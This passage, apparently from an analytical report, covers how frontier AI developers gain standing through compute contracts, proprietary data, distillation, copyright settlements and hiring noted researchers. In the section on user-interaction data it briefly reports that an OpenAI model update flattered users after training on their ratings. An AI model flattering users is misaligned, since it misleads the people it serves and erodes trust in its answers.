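Microsoft later raised its commitment to about $13 billion and built its Copilot assistants on OpenAI's models, so it began to depend on OpenAI as well. It still had a strong fallback. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, Microsoft could offer jobs to OpenAI's staff. Microsoft then took a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board, which it gave up in July 2024 while competition authorities were examining the partnership.

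OpenAI was meanwhile looking for other suppliers. In January 2025 Microsoft exchanged its exclusive position for a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it new business before going elsewhere. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025) reports that by that October OpenAI had announced deals for six gigawatts of computing power with the chip maker AMD and ten with Nvidia, and a $300 billion, five-year partnership with Oracle. AMD gave its customer a stake in its success by granting OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, if OpenAI met certain targets.

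On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring that turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Microsoft received a stake of about 27 per cent and kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. It gave up the right of first refusal, which left OpenAI free to choose its suppliers, but OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

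That promise also made Microsoft more exposed to OpenAI. In January 2026 Microsoft reported $625 billion of commercial contracts that it had yet to fulfil, about 45 per cent of it from OpenAI. Microsoft, too, had begun to diversify, adding Anthropic's models to Copilot in September 2025.

Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement again in April 2026. They say Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud company. Microsoft remains OpenAI's main cloud partner, and new products normally appear on Azure first. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total.

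Microsoft therefore has much less control over where OpenAI buys and sells than it had in 2019, but much larger financial claims on OpenAI. Microsoft may have been glad to give up exclusivity, which would have obliged it to finance nearly all of OpenAI's growth, and to let Oracle and others carry part of the risk. The public evidence can't settle whether Microsoft gave it up willingly or under pressure from OpenAI, because that evidence consists of announcements and Microsoft's accounts. OpenAI's own filing for a share offering is still confidential, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

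### What the Federal Trade Commission found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, could obtain more information. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. Its staff published a report a year later, with many commercial details removed.

The staff found that the cloud companies had received substantial equity and, in some cases, a share of the developer's revenue. They also had consultation rights and some control and exclusivity rights, which varied by partnership. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services. In return, they got compute, sometimes at a discount, and the partners exchanged technical information and staff time.

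Salzburger Nachrichten's *Amazon pumpt Milliarden in KI-Entwickler Anthropic* reported in 2023 that, under Amazon's first deal with Anthropic, Anthropic would run its AI mainly on Amazon's cloud and buy thousands of Amazon's chips, while Amazon and its customers would get preferred access to Anthropic's technology. An investor risks less than the size of its investment suggests when some of the money will come back as sales.

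The FTC staff warned that the partnerships could make compute and skilled engineers harder for other companies to get, make it costly for a developer to change clouds, and give the cloud company sensitive information about a competitor. The staff did not claim that any of this had broken the law, and they did not measure how often it had happened. Their report also predates the restructuring of OpenAI and most of Anthropic's current contracts.

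### Anthropic and its suppliers

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public. According to the filing, the company's strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting shares, while one special share gives its seven founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* adds that the filing caps Amazon's stake at 12 per cent and gives it neither a board seat nor an observer. Anthropic has therefore accepted its suppliers' money without giving them formal control.

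Its contracts tie it more tightly. The table takes minimum commitments from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* and contract dates from an earlier draft, which Reuters described in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes the SpaceX terms from the October filing. The yearly averages are simple divisions, and actual payments may rise or fall over time.

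| Supplier | Commitment | Yearly average | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $114.5 billion, to 2033 | About $16 billion | It must pay any shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion, to April 2036 | About $11 billion | Only after a serious breach by Amazon; otherwise it must pay any shortfall |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion, to 2033 | About $7 billion | Only after a serious breach by Microsoft |
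| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | About $37 billion once SpaceX delivers all the capacity | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027, and so can SpaceX |

Anthropic has followed most of Pfeffer and Salancik's list. It has diversified far beyond Amazon, although Observer reported that Anthropic still called Amazon its "primary training partner" when it expanded its deal with Google in October 2025. It uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and has built software that distributes work among them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*, a summary of a *Fortune* article. This matters because a second supplier gives little protection to a developer whose programs run only on the first supplier's chips. Anthropic can't absorb Amazon, but it is taking over part of a cloud company's work. Under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct, it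 leases chips itself and has partners provide the land, power and buildings.

Anthropic still depends on the three cloud companies to reach customers. Sales through their platforms made up 48 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023, according to Hindustan Times's report on the filing. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Reuters estimated from the 2025 figures that the fee was about 16 cents per dollar of sales, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Anthropic could therefore lose both chips and customers in a quarrel with Amazon. It also warns in the filing that the three companies can see its prices and might favour their own models.

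Amazon and Google would also lose from an abrupt break with Anthropic, because they hold large stakes in the company, earn fees on its sales and expect more than $220 billion from it under the contracts. Such a break is therefore unlikely, but a supplier can apply gentler pressure by delivering late, giving its own researchers the newest chips first, or asking for more at the next negotiation. Outsiders would have trouble noticing any of these.

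### Why SpaceX rents chips to a rival

SpaceX owns xAI, whose Grok models compete with Anthropic's Claude. In February 2026, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, called Claude "misanthropic and evil", according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. Three months later, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre.

Cape Fear Advisors trace the terms of Anthropic's compute deal with SpaceX through both companies' filings. SpaceX's June prospectus describes payments of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for about 325,000 Nvidia chips at two sites. Anthropic's October filing gives a figure of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. Either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice, but only after fixed periods that expire in January and March 2027. The widely reported total of $120.5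 billion is therefore a maximum, which Anthropic will pay only if neither company ends the agreements early.

SpaceX had reason to agree to the deal, which it told investors let it earn money from capacity it wasn't using (凤凰网, *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除*, 2026). An idle chip loses value almost as fast as a busy one. Parekh's *Anthropic’s $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX’s AI Profit* (2026) credits the AI business with SpaceX's first profit as a public company.

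Refusing the deal would have made sense for SpaceX only if doing so had slowed Anthropic down. If Anthropic could have found the chips elsewhere, SpaceX would have lost the rent and gained nothing. But chips were scarce, so the deal probably did help a competitor. Musk wrote that SpaceX, rather than Anthropic, had asked for a short term. A short term fits this trade-off because SpaceX can collect a high rent while chips are scarce and take the chips back if Grok needs them.

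In May, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, asked SpaceX whether it had considered publishing its agreements with Anthropic. A company must publish a contract on which its business substantially depends. SpaceX replied that it did not depend on Anthropic, since the shortage meant it could rent the chips to other customers or use them itself. This is Emerson's second condition, though SpaceX was making a legal argument and had reason to play down its dependence.

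In the third quarter of 2026, a single unnamed customer accounted for 34.5 per cent of SpaceX's revenue, or about $5.03 billion. Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that the customer was Anthropic. If so, the payments equalled roughly half of the $9.86 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure that quarter. SpaceX probably provided a smaller share of Anthropic's computing capacity, since Anthropic says it pays significantly more for short-term compute than for comparable compute under long contracts.

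On these figures, each company relies heavily on the other. Once the 90-day clause becomes available, it helps whichever one has better alternatives. SpaceX can threaten to rent to somebody else if chips are still scarce in 2027, and Anthropic may have to accept worse terms. If new data centres have eased the shortage by then, Anthropic can threaten to leave, and SpaceX would have to replace a third of its revenue. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) describes an unconfirmed note, posted on X in November, that the arrangement would not continue beyond mid-2027. Musk answered that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back, but he expected the opposite. Both remarks could be early bargaining.

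### Does a prominent partner lend status?

A famous supplier might give a young developer credibility as well as chips. Toby Stuart, Ha Hoang and Ralph Hybels tested this idea on biotechnology startups in *Interorganizational Endorsements and the Performance of Entrepreneurial Ventures* (1999). Investors struggle to judge a company whose drug is years from approval. Stuart and his colleagues suspected that investors therefore look at who else has dealt with the company, much as Podolny's bankers trusted an offer from Goldman Sachs.

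Stuart, Hoang and Hybels followed a large sample of venture-backed startups and found that those with prominent alliance partners and corporate investors went public sooner and at higher valuations than otherwise similar startups without them. They concluded that much of the benefit came from the partners' status.

A prominent partner can also choose the best startups, and it may see strengths that don't appear in the data. Statistical controls reduce this problem but can't remove it. Even so, the finding fits OpenAI in 2019 and Anthropic in 2023. Outsiders had little revenue by which to judge either company, but they could infer from Microsoft's or Amazon's investment that a large technology company had looked closely and still wanted to buy in.

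A partner's investment should be a weaker sign that it believes in a company's work when the partner is also selling to that company. A drug company that paid a biotechnology startup usually got its money back only if the research worked, but a cloud company gets part of its investment back as soon as the developer starts renting its servers. A supply deal doesn't always imply approval either, as Musk's opinion of Claude shows.

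A supplier can also gain status from its customer. When AMD announced its agreement with OpenAI in October 2025, its share price rose by about 24 per cent in a day. Investors were certainly counting future sales, but a leading developer had also shown confidence in chips that many of its peers considered second to Nvidia's. Emerson described a similar exchange, in which the weaker party can improve its position by giving the stronger one recognition, which makes the stronger party value the relationship more. A well-regarded developer can therefore bargain with its reputation as well as its money. For example, Amazon and Google gain a persuasive argument for their own chips whenever Anthropic trains a successful model on them.

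### A secure position or a debt?

Anthropic has committed to spend $900.9 billion on compute and chips by 2045, according to a 10 November 2026 amendment to its first public filing. The original filing left the total blank. An amendment of 2 November put it at $895.4 billion, as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* confirms, and several newspapers reported that figure the same month. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the $900.9 billion includes leases as well as purchases. It leaves out $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements without fixed amounts.

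On 18 November Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 a share for its offering of 980 million shares, above the $70 to $78 range it had proposed eight days earlier. The sale raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). About $79.4 billion of that, before fees, went to the company itself. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that the shares closed 17.1 per cent higher on their first day.

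Anthropic presents its compute commitments as a way to secure its position. It told investors that the supply of compute would be the main limit on demand for advanced AI, and its accounts give this some support. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic had too little capacity under long contracts and bought $5 billion of expensive short-term compute in the third quarter. It made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the previous one. The company attributes the loss mainly to this compute and to a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Reserving chips also keeps them from Anthropic's competitors.

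Sceptics regard the same contracts as a debt that limits what Anthropic can do. Tom's Hardware calculates that less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, and most of the rest went to training, research and internal use. A company in trouble would normally cut research first, but Anthropic would still owe the minimum payments if it did.

Some of the financing also gets more expensive if business goes badly. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, again summarising *Fortune*, describes an arrangement with Broadcom, which makes Google's specialised AI chips. Anthropic can cover lease payments by issuing up to $42 billion in notes that convert into shares. The notes carry 9 per cent interest, but if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 per cent and the holder can convert them at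 a 15 per cent discount. Amazon releases up to $15 billion of financing in stages, as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity. These terms let both companies influence how fast Anthropic expands without needing a board seat.

Yet a large debt also puts the creditor at risk. Broadcom has guaranteed part of a separate $63 billion chip lease and could owe about $43 billion if Anthropic stopped paying. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA pointed out that these chips would be harder than Nvidia's to lease to someone else, because fewer customers can use them. Broadcom would therefore have more reason than SpaceX to renegotiate if Anthropic were struggling.

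The burden of Anthropic's compute commitments depends mostly on its revenue growth. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that pace, slightly less than the $70.7 billion due by September 2027. Anthropic could pay that even if its sales stopped growing, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit lines before the share offering. Later payments will be harder to meet. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the total expected by the end of 2030 at $451.6 billion. That leaves an average of about $117 billion a year after September 2027, or 1.7 times annual revenue at the third quarter's pace, before salaries and other expenses.

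OpenAI has made a similar bet. It has promised $550 billion to Microsoft and Oracle alone, while according to a Reuters source cited by The Paypers, it told investors in October 2026 that its annualised revenue was $50 billion. Without a public filing, outsiders can't tell how much of the $550 billion OpenAI could cancel.

Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Anthropic, Amended* that about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments depends on unmet conditions, such as the supplier's own financing, or falls under contracts that can be ended. Anthropic may therefore owe less than the total, but its supply is also less certain. Nearly all of the $213.8 billion falls due after September 2027, while SpaceX can give notice from January. If lenders refused to finance the new data centres, Anthropic would owe less money but need SpaceX's chips more.

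## What does proprietary data add to a developer's position?

Proprietary data can improve a developer's models and strengthen its bargaining position, but it rarely wins admiration directly, because few outsiders can see it. Some of it is also hard to buy. For example, only companies with AI assistants that programmers already use have records of how programmers work with them.

### Four kinds of data

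Developers use four kinds of data: text, records of user interaction, examples and exercises made for training, and the outputs of rivals' models. Models learn language and general knowledge from text, most of it taken from the public web. Developers also license text from newspapers, book publishers and online forums, which gives a model recent facts and material that the open web lacks. In 2024, for example, Reuters reported that Google would pay the forum site Reddit about $60 million a year. Reddit made a deal with OpenAI a few months later, so neither developer gained much advantage over the other.

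A developer's own products generate records of user interaction. If a programmer asks an assistant to repair a faulty function, rejects its first attempt, and keeps the second after deleting a line, the developer can learn which answer was better and what was still wrong with it. It couldn't learn either from the finished program alone. More users produce more records, which may improve the product and attract more users. But users don't always reward good answers. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter users, and blamed the problem partly on a new training signal based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

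Developers also pay people to produce training data, for example by writing good answers or ranking a model's attempts. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI retrained versions of the GPT-3 language model on the work of about 40 contractors. Evaluators preferred the answers of a retrained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion. The retraining had mostly made the small model better at following instructions rather than more knowledgeable.

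More recently, this commissioned data has included training environments, which combine a task, the tools to do it and an automatic check of the result. The model tries the task many times, and training reinforces whatever passed the check. In *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, says engineers specify a problem and how to verify a solution, then large groups of AI agents build and test the environment. The problems have to be hard enough that even frontier models fail, since a model learns nothing from a task it always solves. Cursor claims some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. If so, developers can now produce some of this data with compute instead of experts.

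A developer can cheaply collect the outputs of a rival's model by asking it questions, though the rival's terms of service usually forbid using the answers to train a competing model.

### Meta and Scale AI

Scale AI hires contractors to write and label training data. Until June 2025 it supplied several competing developers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. Meta then invested $14.3 billion for a 49 per cent non-voting stake. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead its new "superintelligence" unit but remained on Scale's board (Nguyen, 2025, *How Meta's $14.3B Scale AI investment triggers shake-up*).

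Google, Scale's largest customer, made plans to leave, according to a Reuters report relayed by Verdict. Google had provided $150 million of Scale's $870 million revenue in 2024 and had planned to spend $200 million in 2025. OpenAI's finance chief said the company would keep working with Scale (Nolan, *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI*, 16 June 2025), but within three days of that report OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing Scale out. Scale had met only a small part of OpenAI's needs, and OpenAI was already winding down the work, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025). Meta's investment may therefore have hastened OpenAI's departure without causing it.

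Meta's deal with Scale raised concerns that Meta would gain a view of its rivals' work, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*. Customers had reason to worry even if Scale never shared their files, because an order for thousands of worked examples in tax law, for instance, suggests what a customer's current model does badly and what its next product might be. Scale promised not to share confidential information with Meta, but customers could not easily check this and had other suppliers to choose from. Some of those suppliers reported a surge of interest from developers looking for "neutral" partners, according to *OpenAI drops Scale AI as a data provider following Meta deal*.

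Scale had thus been selling its neutrality as part of its service, and Meta's investment made that neutrality less valuable. A month later Scale laid off about 14 per cent of its staff, and its new chief executive said this was because the company had expanded too fast. Meta could not deprive its rivals of labelled data, because they could order it elsewhere. The $200 million that Google had planned to pay Scale was about 0.2 per cent of its parent company's capital spending that year.

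It's also unclear whether Meta got better data. TechCrunch reported in August 2025 that researchers in the new unit considered Scale's data poor and preferred its competitors, though Meta disputed this. The $14.3 billion can't be treated as the price of data alone, because Meta was also recruiting Wang.

### SpaceX and Cursor

SpaceX and Cursor announced a partnership in April 2026. SpaceX would provide compute and could buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay a $10 billion fee, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*. SpaceX decided in June to buy Cursor and completed the purchase on 14 August.

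SpaceX and Cursor had already released Grok 4.5 together on 8 July. Cursor says the training included "trillions of tokens of Cursor data", covering how people and AI agents worked with code and software tools. For comparison, DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in total. SpaceX had therefore benefited from Cursor's data before it owned the company. The purchase made that access permanent and kept competitors from buying Cursor.

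The records probably have gaps, because Cursor does not train on the data of customers who switch on its privacy mode, and companies with the most sensitive code have the most reason to switch it on. Cursor also sold access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic long before it built its own, so its records may contain those models' answers. Cursor didn't say in its announcement whether it had removed them.

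Musk called Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model", after Anthropic's Opus line, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) mentions a company chart in which Grok 4.5 beats Opus 4.8 on several tests. The Information was less impressed, noting that SpaceX was late to the market and that a coding model was not new. SpaceX and Cursor have not published a version of Grok 4.5 trained without Cursor's data, so outsiders can't separate the data's effect from the effects of more compute or better methods.

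Composer 2.5, an earlier Cursor model, is better evidence that the company had something valuable. Cursor built it by further training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on a coding index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Competitors could have started from the same Kimi model, so any advantage over them must come from what Cursor added. Those additions included data, which Cursor did not disclose, but also its training methods and the software around the model.

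Investors could not price the data separately either. PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026), a note for investors, estimated SpaceX's price for Cursor at 30 times Cursor's annualised revenue of $2 billion. PitchBook argued that SpaceX was paying for the model, the "data flywheel" and the customers together. This makes sense, because Cursor would stop getting new records if its customers left.

### Cutting off a competitor's access

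Developers sell access to their models to companies that build products on them, and some of these companies later become competitors or join one. In June 2025, after press reports that OpenAI was about to buy the AI coding tool Windsurf for $3 billion, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models. Windsurf's chief executive complained that Anthropic had given less than five days' notice. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI and that Anthropic was short of compute.

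OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July. Google hired Windsurf's leaders, the startup Cognition bought the rest of the company, and Windsurf regained full access to Claude. Anthropic was still so short of capacity that month that it announced new limits for its own coding customers. Rivalry is therefore a more convincing explanation than a capacity shortage for why Anthropic had restricted Windsurf's access.

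OpenAI took a similar step after SpaceX bought Cursor. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, a notice dated 28 August 2026, OpenAI proposed to end Cursor's access on 12 November and refused to supply future models. Its contract let it cancel within a limited time after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI gave distrust as its reason, alleging that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought the company. It also cited Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. In 2022, Musk had ended OpenAI's access to Twitter's data, for which OpenAI was paying about $2 million a year, according to the *New York Times*.

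The research firm IDC (2026) also saw a competitive motive, because the cut-off would remove a leading alternative to Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. The damage to Cursor would have been small. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, put OpenAI's share of Cursor's traffic at about 5 per cent, and customers could still have connected their own OpenAI accounts or used Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. Truell complained that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", much as Scale's customers had trusted Scale.

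European law would have offered Cursor little help. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026), the EU's rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who choose to leave a provider but not those whose provider drops them.

Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown promised more compute for Claude in Cursor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. This was the opposite of what Anthropic had done to Windsurf. Anthropic seems to have earned far more from Cursor's users than OpenAI did, and it may also have wanted to stay on good terms with SpaceX, which rents it chips.

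OpenAI extended access when the deadline arrived instead of carrying out the shutoff, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including OpenAI's flagship model, Astra. The agreement includes stronger protections over how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their outputs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), but the companies did not disclose the financial terms.

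OpenAI has not explained why it changed course. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats guesses from TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its share offering and that SpaceX hoped to rent it chips. Threatening the cut-off seems to have gained OpenAI more than carrying it out would have, since OpenAI obtained promises about its outputs and kept the customers.

### Distillation

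Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher many questions, discards the bad answers and trains the student to produce the rest. The teacher may have needed thousands of attempts to learn to solve a type of problem, but the student only has to imitate the successful ones.

In its 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek measured the benefit of training another model on R1's answers. It trained a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. That model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, without R1's answers, solved 47 per cent.

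Imitation can also make a model seem better than it is. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the results nearly as good as ChatGPT, but more careful tests found little improvement on tasks that the copied answers did not cover. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident style better than its knowledge. Models trained on R1's outputs had an advantage because they could copy its written reasoning as well as its final answers. OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning partly to protect its competitive advantage.

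DeepSeek responded to OpenAI's accusation of distillation in material published with its R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025. It denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers those models had written. Both claims could be true, because so much machine-written text is now online that a developer can train on a rival's outputs without querying the rival's models.

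Anthropic made a broader accusation in February 2026, alleging that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By its count, MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. MiniMax's total is some sixteen times the number of examples in DeepSeek's own experiment, while DeepSeek's is less than a fifth of that number. If Anthropic's figures are right, distillation could have contributed a lot to MiniMax's models but would explain little of DeepSeek's success. Anthropic did not publish the account records, so outsiders can't check its attribution.

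Musk's admission about xAI shows that the practice isn't confined to China. American developers also face the objection that they trained their own models on other people's writing without asking. American copyright does not protect text written entirely by a machine, so these developers have few legal remedies and have to rely mainly on contracts and blocking suspicious accounts.

Distillation weakens a data advantage because buyers can train their own models on the answers a developer sells. A company may pay experts for a year to improve its model's legal reasoning, and a competitor may then copy part of the result in weeks. The competitor still has to know what to ask, and it can only copy abilities that the original model already has.

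### What rights holders have gained

Three authors, led by the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued Anthropic in 2024 for training on their books without permission. In June 2025 federal judge William Alsup ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, an exception to copyright, and that Anthropic could also scan printed books it had bought. But he did not extend fair use to the more than seven million pirated copies it had kept.

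Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' piracy claims, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books. American law allows up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, so a jury could in theory have awarded over $70 billion. The settlement, which the court preliminarily approved in September 2025, covers only past conduct and doesn't license future training. Developers also got a ruling that they can train on books they buy. Half a million books at $30 each would cost $15 million, a hundredth of the settlement.

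Two days after Alsup's decision, another federal judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a similar case because the authors had not shown that its models harmed the market for their books. But he added that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. The legal uncertainty helps publishers sell licences. OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years.

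Legal costs weigh most on small companies. The settlement equaled more than three months of Anthropic's revenue when the company agreed to it, but only about eight days at the pace of the third quarter of 2026. Ross Intelligence, a startup that used material from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters to build a search tool, closed in 2021 because it could not afford to keep fighting the publisher's lawsuit. The court ruled against Ross on fair use only in 2025.

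Copyright therefore probably favours rich incumbents, though less than the size of the Bartz settlement suggests. A newcomer can buy books cheaply and skip most of the initial training by starting from an open-weight model, as Cursor did with Kimi. It would find it harder to pay for Reddit's posts or survive several years in court. Among the richest developers, licences make little difference to rank because publishers can sell the same text to all of them.

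### Why secret data brings little reputation

A dataset can make its creators famous if they give it away. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues published ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, in 2009. Thousands of researchers used it and cited her team, which fits Merton's account of how scientists gain credit. The contest based on ImageNet also made AlexNet famous.

A frontier developer can rarely publish its data, because doing so would help competitors, expose users' private records and give rights holders evidence for lawsuits. Since August 2025 the EU has required developers to publish a summary of the content used to train new general-purpose models. The summary describes the sources only broadly, partly to protect trade secrets, so researchers can't use it to judge whether a company chose its data well.

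Secrecy can even cast doubt on good results. Cursor admitted that an old copy of its code had accidentally entered Grok 4.5's training data, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench, the company's coding test. Outsiders learned of this only because Cursor told them. When a developer keeps its training data secret, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a model scored well because it learned a skill or because the data contained the answers.

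Investors are the main exception. They can't inspect the data either, but they can count a company's users and guess what their records might be worth. Cursor's data helped justify a $60 billion price before anyone outside the two companies had seen what the data added to Grok.

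## Why do a few researchers raise a developer's standing so much?

When a developer hires a well-known researcher, investors and other researchers can react to her reputation that day, but they may wait a year or more to learn whether her work has improved the company's models.

### What a noted researcher brings

A developer that hires such a researcher gets her skill, especially her judgement about which ideas are worth an expensive test. It also gets her unwritten knowledge. If she watched a large training run fail at her old company, she knows which remedies didn't work, and most failures of this kind never appear in a paper. Her contract forbids her to take files, but she still remembers which approaches failed.

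Good judgement is worth more when it directs more compute. The economist Sherwin Rosen argued in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) that small differences in talent produce enormous differences in pay when one person's work can serve a very large market. A large compute budget has a similar effect. If a developer spends $10 billion a year on experiments and training, a researcher whose advice saves 2 per cent of it is worth $200 million a year to the company. The same advice would save a university laboratory with a $1 million budget only $20,000. The 2 per cent is doubtful, because hundreds of people work on a frontier model and their employer can rarely tell how much any one of them contributed.

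A well-known researcher also sends investors a signal, as a prominent partner does, and attracts other recruits. Talented researchers want talented colleagues, so each hesitates to join an unknown team until others have joined. A famous founder gives them reason to expect that the others will come.

The signal and the recruits that a few researchers bring can help a company before it has a product, because both depend on expectations. Investors pay for compute because they expect a strong team, and researchers join because they expect compute. If enough people believe in the company, it gets the compute and researchers it needs to meet some of their expectations.

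### Companies that investors valued for their founders

Safe Superintelligence is an extreme case. Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of AlexNet and formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Three months later, with ten employees, it raised $1 billion at a reported valuation of $5 billion, or $500 million per employee. It planned to spend the money on compute and hiring. By April 2025 the reported valuation was $32 billion, and the company still had no product.

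Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. In July it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. Its first product, a service for adapting open-weight models, followed in October.

These investors may have been paying for more than fame, because Sutskever's record is evidence of skill, even if it can't guarantee another success. They could also hope to get their money back without a successful product, because a large company might pay for the team. Google had done roughly that in 2024, when it hired the founders of the chatbot startup Character.AI as part of a licensing deal.

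Both companies soon lost founders. Gross left Safe Superintelligence for Meta in June 2025, after Meta tried to buy the company, according to CNBC. Andrew Tulloch left Thinking Machines Lab for Meta that October, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Fried (2026), in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*, reports that Metz moved to Meta in August. In March, two months after Zoph and Metz left, Nvidia still invested in Thinking Machines Lab and agreed to supply it with at least a gigawatt of computing systems. Investors evidently remained confident after several founders left. But Murati and Sutskever stayed, so neither case shows what would happen if the best-known founder left.

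### What colleagues lose when a star disappears

It is hard to measure how much a star helps colleagues, because good scientists choose to work with one another. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, got around this by studying sudden deaths. From 10,349 elite life scientists, they selected 112 who had died unexpectedly while still active in research, and followed their co-authors at American medical schools. They compared each co-author with a scientist of similar age and output whose own famous collaborator had not died. Because the timing of a sudden death is unrelated to how the co-authors' careers were going, any gap that opened afterward was probably due to the loss.

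The co-authors' output, weighted by journal standing, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and did not recover. Each star had 47 such co-authors on average, so together they lost about as much output as two to four of them would normally have produced.

Azoulay and his colleagues then asked what the co-authors had lost. Those who worked on the topics closest to the star's saw a larger fall, of 12.2 per cent. Co-authors of the most cited stars also lost more than others, but co-authors of the best-funded stars did not. Whether the star had recently sat on federal grant panels made no clear difference. Azoulay and his colleagues concluded that the co-authors had mainly lost a source of ideas, not a patron, though they couldn't rule out that some stars had helped their friends through influence over journals.

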